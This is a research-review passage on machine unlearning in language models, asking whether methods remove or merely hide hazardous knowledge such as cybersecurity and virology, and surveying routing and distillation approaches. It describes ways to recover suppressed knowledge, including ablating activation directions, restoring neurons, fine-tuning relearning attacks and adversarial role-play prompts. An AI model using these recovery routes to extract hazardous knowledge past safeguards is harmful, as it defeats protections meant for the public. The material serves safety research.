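The models' knowledge was hidden in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that disrupts later computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. The methods that did best on the usual test mostly seem to work this way, so the lowest score may come from a strong disturbance rather than thorough removal.

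For two methods of this kind, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers found the average direction in which unlearning had shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions. When they removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, because removing the same direction for every question can hardly supply hundreds of different answers. It also suggests that some of the nine models that passed the ranking test still contain the knowledge, since a score of 32–47% would pass that test, and the K-FADE and CUT models evidently contained much more knowledge than those scores showed. In Arditi and Chughtai's experiment with RMU, removing one direction restored most of the lost accuracy in biology, which also suggests that the knowledge was hidden.

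In the other pattern, the model seems to form the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. This happened with gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forget set), negative preference optimization (NPO), SimNPO, and TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. These methods amplified neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50 but by hundreds for TAR. Comparing the model before and after unlearning reveals these neurons, but a search for cybersecurity knowledge that compares the forget set with the retain set would probably miss them, because they are active on both.

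In several of the models, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Those neurons had probably been blocking answers that the rest of the model could still produce. Restoring them could in principle have put the knowledge back, but a single fact usually involves dozens or hundreds of neurons, so a few dozen are unlikely to hold answers to many unrelated questions.

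### Neurons that oppose the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to measure this kind of blocking directly. They call a neuron a spurious unlearning neuron if unlearning has made it push against the right answer. Their neurons include the individual numbers that attention blocks compute, as well as the hidden units of feed-forward blocks. For each one, they estimate its influence on the answer as

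influence = activation × (rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation).

A positive value means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means the neuron opposes it. The researchers compute this value for every token of the question, before and after unlearning. They take each neuron's most positive and most negative values and average each over the forget set. Supporting influence should fall if unlearning removed the knowledge, and opposing influence should grow if unlearning only hid it.

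The researchers tested several common unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 3B using FaithUn, a set of questions about celebrities. For most methods, opposing influence grew much more than supporting influence fell. They conclude that training mostly causes additional neurons to oppose the knowledge and leaves the neurons that carry it intact.

One problem with the measure is that a neuron's influence on a probability depends on how confident the model is. With two possible answers, if P is the probability of the right one and m is the gap between their scores, then

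influence on P = P(1 − P) × influence on m.

Suppose unlearning lowers P from 0.95 to 0.5. The factor P(1 − P) rises from 0.0475 to 0.25. A neuron that lowers m by 1 both before and after unlearning then appears to oppose the answer about five times as strongly as before. A neuron that raises m by 1 also appears to support the answer more strongly, so the measure shows no loss of support. Falling confidence could therefore produce some of the reported pattern. If P fell almost to zero, the factor would shrink and support would appear to fall. Measuring each neuron's effect on m would avoid both errors.

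Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called SSIUU. It adds a penalty to gradient difference, an unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. At each training step, the penalty discourages changes in the influence of parts that oppose the answer, so training has to lower the answer's score by weakening the parts that support it. SSIUU keeps the opposition that existed before unlearning because the model may need it for ordinary language.

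They fine-tuned each edited model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and then asked it the rest. In a second test, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions. Every method started from 0% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on forgotten questions after fine-tuning, first for Llama 3.2 3B and then for Qwen2.5 3B.

| Method | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% | After ordinary instructions |
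|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% / 52.6% | 73.3% / 66.7% | 16.7% / 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% / 27.8% | 54.8% / 42.9% | 33.3% / 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% / 23.3% | 18.8% / 47.9% | 18.6% / 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% / 42.1% | 75.5% / 46.7% | 14.3% / 23.8% |
| KLUE | 57.1% / 33.3% | 63.0% / 47.9% | 28.3% / 22.7% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% / 4.8% | 14.3% / 29.4% | 13.3% / 13.0% |

The most useful comparison is between gradient difference and SSIUU, because only the penalty separates them. Less knowledge came back with the penalty in all six tests. SSIUU also kept more of the facts in the retain set. Llama's accuracy on those facts was 89.2% before unlearning, 84.7% after SSIUU and 81.0% after gradient difference.

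Random guessing on FaithUn gets about 33%, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A model that had lost the knowledge but was willing to guess would score higher than SSIUU did in any of these tests. Nearly all the scores in the last column are also no higher than guessing, so they are weak evidence that ordinary instructions brought knowledge back. The exception is gradient ascent on Qwen, at 63.6%. Some of the tests may also have had only about 20 questions, since 4.76% is one in 21 and 68.42% is 13 in 19. If so, small differences between methods mean little.

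### Networks small enough to read

Nobody can tell whether a large model still contains a fact by reading its weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) uses networks simple enough to check this way. Each two-layer network learns a logical formula such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or variables 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all true". Each group of variables is a clause, which stands for one concept. Some neurons detect clauses, and their input weights show which variables belong together. Other neurons suppress false alarms.

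The researchers made the networks forget one clause while still recognizing the others. They used three methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause.
- Task-vector subtraction first trains a copy to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original network.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the clause.

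They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and counted a clause as recovered when the network detected it 80% of the time. The table gives the median recovery time in epochs for formulas whose clauses share no variables. The last column shows how far the clause's weights in the detecting neurons had turned from their original direction, where 0 means no turn and 1 means a right angle.

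| Method | Fine-tuned on the forgotten clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on other clauses only | Turn in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37, with 54% not recovering | 0.000 |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14, with 17% not recovering | 0.004 |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered | 1.013 |

After gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, fine-tuning often brought back the forgotten clause, even when the fine-tuning data didn't contain it. The weights had barely changed direction, so the original pattern was still there.

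A made-up neuron can show how such a small change produces complete forgetting. Suppose it gives each of a clause's four variables a weight of 1 and fires when the total for the true variables exceeds 3.5, so it fires only when all four are true. Reducing each weight to 0.85 lowers the maximum total to 3.4, and the neuron's detection rate falls from 100% to zero. But 85% of each weight remains, in the same proportions, so any later training that lowers the threshold to 3.3 would immediately restore the neuron's ability to detect the clause.

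Distillation is a useful baseline because the new network never trained on the clause. It took 17 epochs to learn the clause, compared with 7 for the original network after gradient ascent, so the original network had a clear head start. The new network also failed to learn the clause from data that mixed it with the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the structure it had built for those clauses didn't easily accommodate a new one. If so, slow relearning can reflect how a network has organized its other knowledge, as well as how little of the target remains.

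The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning restored the clause by chance or by reversing the erasure. For each neuron and clause, they compared the weight changes from fine-tuning with those from erasure. On average, between 91% and 100% of the fine-tuning movement lay along the same line as the erasure changes, compared with about 42% for a random movement in four dimensions. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding.

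That conclusion may be right, but the four variables in a clause play identical roles, so almost any training would move their weights by similar amounts, and so would erasure. Both movements would then lie along the same line even if fine-tuning weren't reversing anything in particular. The return of detection is better evidence than the percentage.

### Putting features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (February 2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. They built the classifiers by taking a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuning it separately on two ten-class datasets. The class to be forgotten was birds in one dataset and gas pumps in the other.

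The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features specific to the forgotten class at three layers. Setting these features to zero in the original model lowered accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and changed accuracy on other classes by less than one. They then showed each picture to both the original and the edited model, and adjusted the edited model's features with the formula

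new value = edited value + 10 × (original value − edited value).

If later layers then recognized the class again, the researchers counted the knowledge as suppressed. After eight of the 12 methods, accuracy returned to more than 80% at one or more layers on both datasets, and most of these methods had scored 0% before. Methods that weaken selected weights did better. After Selective Synaptic Dampening, for example, accuracy returned to at most 48.3% for birds and 38.6% for gas pumps. Only EU-K, which resets layers instead of adjusting them, stayed at 0% throughout.

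The test pushes features past their original values instead of only restoring them. If a feature has a value of 5 in the original model and 2 in the edited one, the formula sets it to 32. A push that large could make a classifier output "bird" for any image. Applying the same push to pictures of trucks would show whether the test reveals hidden knowledge or the push itself produces the answer.

One result supports this concern. One of the 12 methods went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it without the forgotten class, birds. The resulting model had 0% accuracy on birds, but the test raised this to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues explain that the model already had features for birds from pretraining. Those features matter if the goal is to remove everything the model knows about birds. But if the goal is to remove the effect of the bird pictures in the second dataset, there is nothing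 to remove, because this model never trained on them. Since it fails the test anyway, the test can't be used to check whether a deletion request was carried out.

EU-K's perfect score is ambiguous too. If the layers it resets come after the restored features, the reset layers may be unable to use those features. The earlier layers could still contain everything they had learned about birds. Training a new classifier on the earlier layers' activations could test this.

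### Recovery by prompting alone

All these tests require access to a model's weights or activations. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) instead tested what a user could recover just by asking differently. The researchers were from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft also presented the results in a post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026).

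One study trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. It measured forget quality, which is how similar the resulting model is to one that never trained on the forgotten authors. Two methods changed only the prompt, and their forget quality fell almost to zero as the number of forgotten authors grew. The other four were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. Several of these four scored above 0.91 out of 1 after forgetting two authors.

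The researchers then attacked these four edited models with eight types of prompt, including role-play, hypothetical scenarios and multiple choice. Another language model wrote the prompts and revised them when they failed. The researchers tested 40 questions about the two authors with each prompt type on each model, collecting 1,280 responses. A judge model scored how much of the right answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning.

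Unlearning lowered the success rate by only 3 to 15 points. But a lenient threshold and repeated attempts can make guesses look like recovered knowledge, and some prompts gave the model part of a text to complete. Running the same attacks on a model that never learned about the two authors would show how much of the success rate comes from these effects. The researchers also checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven, so the smaller differences between methods may not be real.

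The high forget-quality scores don't contradict this, because with only 40 questions the test behind them can easily miss a difference between two models.

Asking the questions in seven other languages, without any adversarial wording, revealed the answers in only 2.95% of cases. The model learned about the authors in English, so it might have struggled with German or Japanese questions about them even before unlearning. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning carried over to those languages.

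### Whether small units hide more than large ones

In these results, the size of the edited unit doesn't reliably predict whether knowledge is removed or hidden. Gradient ascent can change every weight in a model, and RMU trains whole matrices, yet both often leave the knowledge recoverable. Any change that satisfies the loss is enough for training, and the easiest one may be to add a single new direction or amplify some neurons, however many weights the editor allows to change.

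Restricting the edit to neurons that carry the target knowledge doesn't solve this either. KLUE, one of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, updates only neurons it has linked to that knowledge. After fine-tuning on part of the forget set, its models recovered more than those trained with gradient difference in all four tests. The choice of neurons may not explain the difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways. But the result still shows that editing the right neurons is not enough if training can lower the loss by making them suppress the answer.

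The edits that held up best in the small networks and the image classifiers replaced weights instead of adjusting them. Distillation built a new network, and EU-K reset layers and retrained them. Both take a lot of compute for a language model, because the new weights have to be trained to do everything else the old ones did. Among edits that need less compute, Llama regained less of the targeted knowledge after Suslik and colleagues' edits to embeddings and feed-forward directions than after RMU or CRISP.

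A model may still recall a fact after a small edit. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, so an edit to ten neurons will probably leave some of them open. Rewording the question might be enough to activate one of these, or fine-tuning might strengthen one that was too weak to produce the answer by itself. Edits to attention heads have the same problem. Editing a layer closes more paths, but not those that bypass it.

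Some precise edits also create opposition deliberately. Farrell and colleagues clamp a feature to a negative value, PISCES writes a negative amount of a feature into neurons, and several methods flip the sign of attention heads. Yang and colleagues' measure might therefore detect hiding in these edits too, even though training didn't produce it. Applying the measure after deleting a feature or head, and again after reversing the same one, would show how much of the effect comes from opposition.

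Relearning scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning reverses an edit or restores the knowledge through other weights. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning each edited model twice, once with the edited weights frozen and once with all the others frozen. If the knowledge returns while the edited weights are frozen, other parts of the model can supply it, and the edit should have covered more of them. If it returns only when the edited weights can change, the edit was in the right place but too easy to reverse. A model that never learned the target knowledge should go through the same training as a control. Comparing edits to neurons, heads, directions and layers this way would show whether edits to small units fail because they miss part of the knowledge or because of how the editing method changes those units.

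## Giving knowledge its own removable part during training

All the edits described so far start from a finished model, whose training put the knowledge wherever that reduced the loss. A developer who is still training the model can instead reserve some neurons or attention heads for a topic, direct what the model learns about the topic into them, and delete them afterwards, so nobody has to search for the knowledge. Models with up to 5 billion parameters that were edited this way resisted relearning the topic about as well as models trained without data on it.

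### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients used to update the weights. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by numbers that depend on the text, without changing the forward pass. Multiplying by 1 leaves an update unchanged, and multiplying by 0 blocks it. For text labeled as virology, a developer could block the updates to every neuron except the reserved ones.

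To make a topic removable, the researchers add neurons to some layers of an untrained model and route the labeled text to those neurons during training. They then delete the neurons and repair the damage with a little fine-tuning on the retain set.

They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, a fifth of the data. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering (training only on the other stories) resisted relearning best. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 of the forget stories. But routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the harm grew as the researchers routed more text.

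In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After they deleted those neurons, repaired the model and retrained it on two hazardous biology texts, its loss was 0.182 higher on such texts and 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. It therefore gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on hazardous biology and 3% less on web text. The effect on biology was modest, but it was nearly as large on words they hadn't routed.

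### Why unlabeled text collects there too

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related text "absorption" and propose a three-step explanation. First, routing the labeled text creates neurons that are useful for the whole topic. Those neurons then also fire on unlabeled text about the topic and improve the predictions there. This leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the model learns less from that text.

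For example, suppose the model should output 1 on virology text, and the reserved neurons already supply 0.9. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for the other neurons is proportional to the remaining error of 0.1, so they get a tenth of the update they would get if the reserved neurons output 0.

The explanation requires the reserved neurons to be active during training on unlabeled text. In DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own feed-forward blocks, the block for the forget set ran only on labeled text, and deleting it removed nothing unless every forget story was labeled.

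Absorption can also affect knowledge that an editor wants to keep. In a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became aligned with that coordinate, so deleting the coordinate would probably damage what the model knows about other states.

### Selective gradient masking

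*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellows program, introduced a variant called selective gradient masking. On text labeled as containing the target knowledge, it computes every gradient normally and then cancels the updates to the general weights. The earlier method blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights. Selective gradient masking trains all the weights on unlabeled text, but on text confidently labeled as safe it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

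The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. If they had instead filtered the labeled Spanish out of the training data, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens. The share of unlabeled Spanish that leaked into the general weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

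They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and compared the method with two filters. The weak filter dropped the biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation ordinary training would need to reach the same loss, so a higher number means worse performance. A negative number means the model did better than ordinary training, because text on other topics had replaced the filtered articles.

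| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter did, presumably because articles with other labels also contain some biology. The 5% penalty on general topics is small, but the 38% penalty on neighbouring subjects is serious for a developer who wants the model to keep its knowledge of ordinary medicine.

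To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps for the masked and strictly filtered models, 325 for the weakly filtered model and 50 for a model that had RMU applied after training. The 350 steps used 92 million biology tokens, about two thirds of the biology text in the original training data. A control experiment with filtered models stopped early in training suggested that the masked model's slow relearning wasn't just due to its being a weaker model. In that experiment, though, the masked model recovered faster at first than the weakly filtered one, so some of its biology knowledge may have been removed only superficially.

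### Separate modules for several topics

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, gives each topic its own small group of neurons in every layer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it at AE Studio with Anthropic and described it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time. A company could then keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else.

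How often they do sets the trade-off. The researchers score performance by the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model. In a 26-million-parameter model of children's stories, never letting the general weights learn from the special topics gave a score of 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. Always letting them learn raised these to 0.97 and 0.89. The researchers chose 30% for the main experiment on stories, with these results:

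| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, then a low-rank adapter per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set, and fine-tuning reversed nearly all of its effect. The scores of 0.77 and 0.78 on removed topics are high because most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens also appears in stories about other things.

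An 800-million-parameter model gave similar results with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM removed each topic about as well as filtering did and barely affected general performance. It also resisted relearning about as well as filtering, though the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens per topic, far fewer than in Shilov and colleagues' test. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

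GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels deleted, removed topics scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, while general performance was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering. The researchers deleted those labels at random, but real classifiers may consistently miss the same kinds of text, such as a hazardous passage in a harmless document. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

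In one experiment with 100-million-parameter models, the researchers built GRAM's modules from either extra neurons or low-rank adapters with the same number of weights, and got nearly the same results. Changing the training procedure made more difference than switching between neurons and adapters.

As model size increased across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and filtering removed knowledge more effectively relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models still predicted the removed topics better than smaller ones did. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's 5-billion-parameter model unexpectedly good at the topic it kept.

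Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. In July 2026, Anthropic mentioned this research as a possible way to make models with public weights safer, because a developer could delete the hazardous modules before publishing the rest.

### What has to be decided before training

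With masking or GRAM, the developer must choose the topics before training starts, so neither method helps when someone later asks the developer to remove a novel that nobody labeled.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, avoid that choice by making every source removable. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are active for every article and another 8,000 that are each active only for some. An article's title determines which random 100 of the 8,000 are active for it, and different articles can have some of these neurons in common. Facts found in many articles mostly end up in the 500 neurons that are always active, while facts unique to one article mostly end up in the 100 selected by its title.

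When the researchers switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost most facts found only in the first article and kept facts that also appeared in others. It then behaved much like a model retrained without the article. In a separate test, the removal of the Harry Potter books withstood a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

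Switching an article's neurons off leaves their weights in place, so anyone with the model and the article's title could work out which ones to switch back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can permanently set those weights to zero instead. But two articles share an average of 1.25 of their 100 neurons, so each deletion slightly damages other articles. About 55 deletions would zero half of the 8,000 neurons. The method therefore suits a developer who keeps the weights private better than one who publishes them.

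Developers can also add removable neurons to an already trained model before training it further. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to isolate cheating on tasks in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The method can isolate only what the model learns after the neurons are added.

Some skills may not separate from general knowledge, however early in training the developer tries to isolate them. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. Deleting a virology module leaves whatever the general weights learned from ordinary biology, as does filtering virology papers out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could supply missing information in the prompt. Their study and the GRAM study measured only how well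 models predict text, so neither shows whether a dangerous skill was removed.

### Imitating a model that never learned the skill

Removable parts don't help a developer whose model has already learned the topic in the ordinary way. For such a model, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the best result that training on outputs could achieve:

1. Train one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English only.
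2. Train the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages until they almost match.
3. Train a randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only model in the same way.
4. Fine-tune all three on Korean for 500 steps.

The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized one took about as long as the English-only model. The same thing happened when the task was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Comparing outputs therefore isn't enough to show that a model meets the never-trained standard, because a model can match the outputs of one that was never trained on the data and still fail a relearning test.

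A developer normally has no English-only model to distill from, so the researchers used an unlearned model instead. They applied MaxEnt, RMU or gradient difference to the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized copy. The copies resisted relearning much better than the models they were distilled from, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. They were less robust when the first edit was worse. On arithmetic, copies of the RMU model were less robust than copies of the MaxEnt model. RMU had left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt.

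Training a new copy costs nearly as much as starting again. UNDO, a cheaper version, damages the unlearned model's weights w instead of discarding them:

new starting weights = (1 − α)w + αβN

Here N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new model keeps 40% of each old weight and adds a little noise. Distillation then repairs it until it regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once.

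Higher values of α made removal more robust, but the model took longer to repair. For Korean, robustness increased roughly in proportion to the computation used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic required an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and labels on only 0.01% of the training data. Companies that already distill large models into smaller ones could unlearn first with little extra computation.

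### Can an edit to a finished model be robust?

One of the researchers behind these experiments has since argued that it may be misguided to look for a robust edit that takes little compute. On this view, training produces weights that are useful for prediction and support many skills at once. Removing one skill means rebuilding that shared structure, and the compute required depends on how much has to change. A low-compute edit leaves most of the structure alone, so fine-tuning only has to reconnect it to the output. The researcher presents this as a personal view and has no formal proof.

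UNDO is the strongest evidence that a finished model can be edited robustly, since it starts from one and keeps part of its weights. But the amount of compute it needs supports the narrower claim that robust removal is computationally demanding. Its results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, where Lee and colleagues had enough compute to distill on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. UNDO still slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off.

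Suslik and colleagues' combination of embedding and feed-forward edits is still the best evidence that a robust edit can take little compute, although part of its resistance to fine-tuning may come from damage to how the model processes the edited words.

A method can also make relearning harder without removing every trace of the knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes training on text from the forbidden topic to see which neurons' inputs rise, then pushing those inputs so far below zero that almost no gradient passes through. Sondej and colleagues credited the same effect for their success with input weights. Someone who has the weights could still reset those neurons and train them again.
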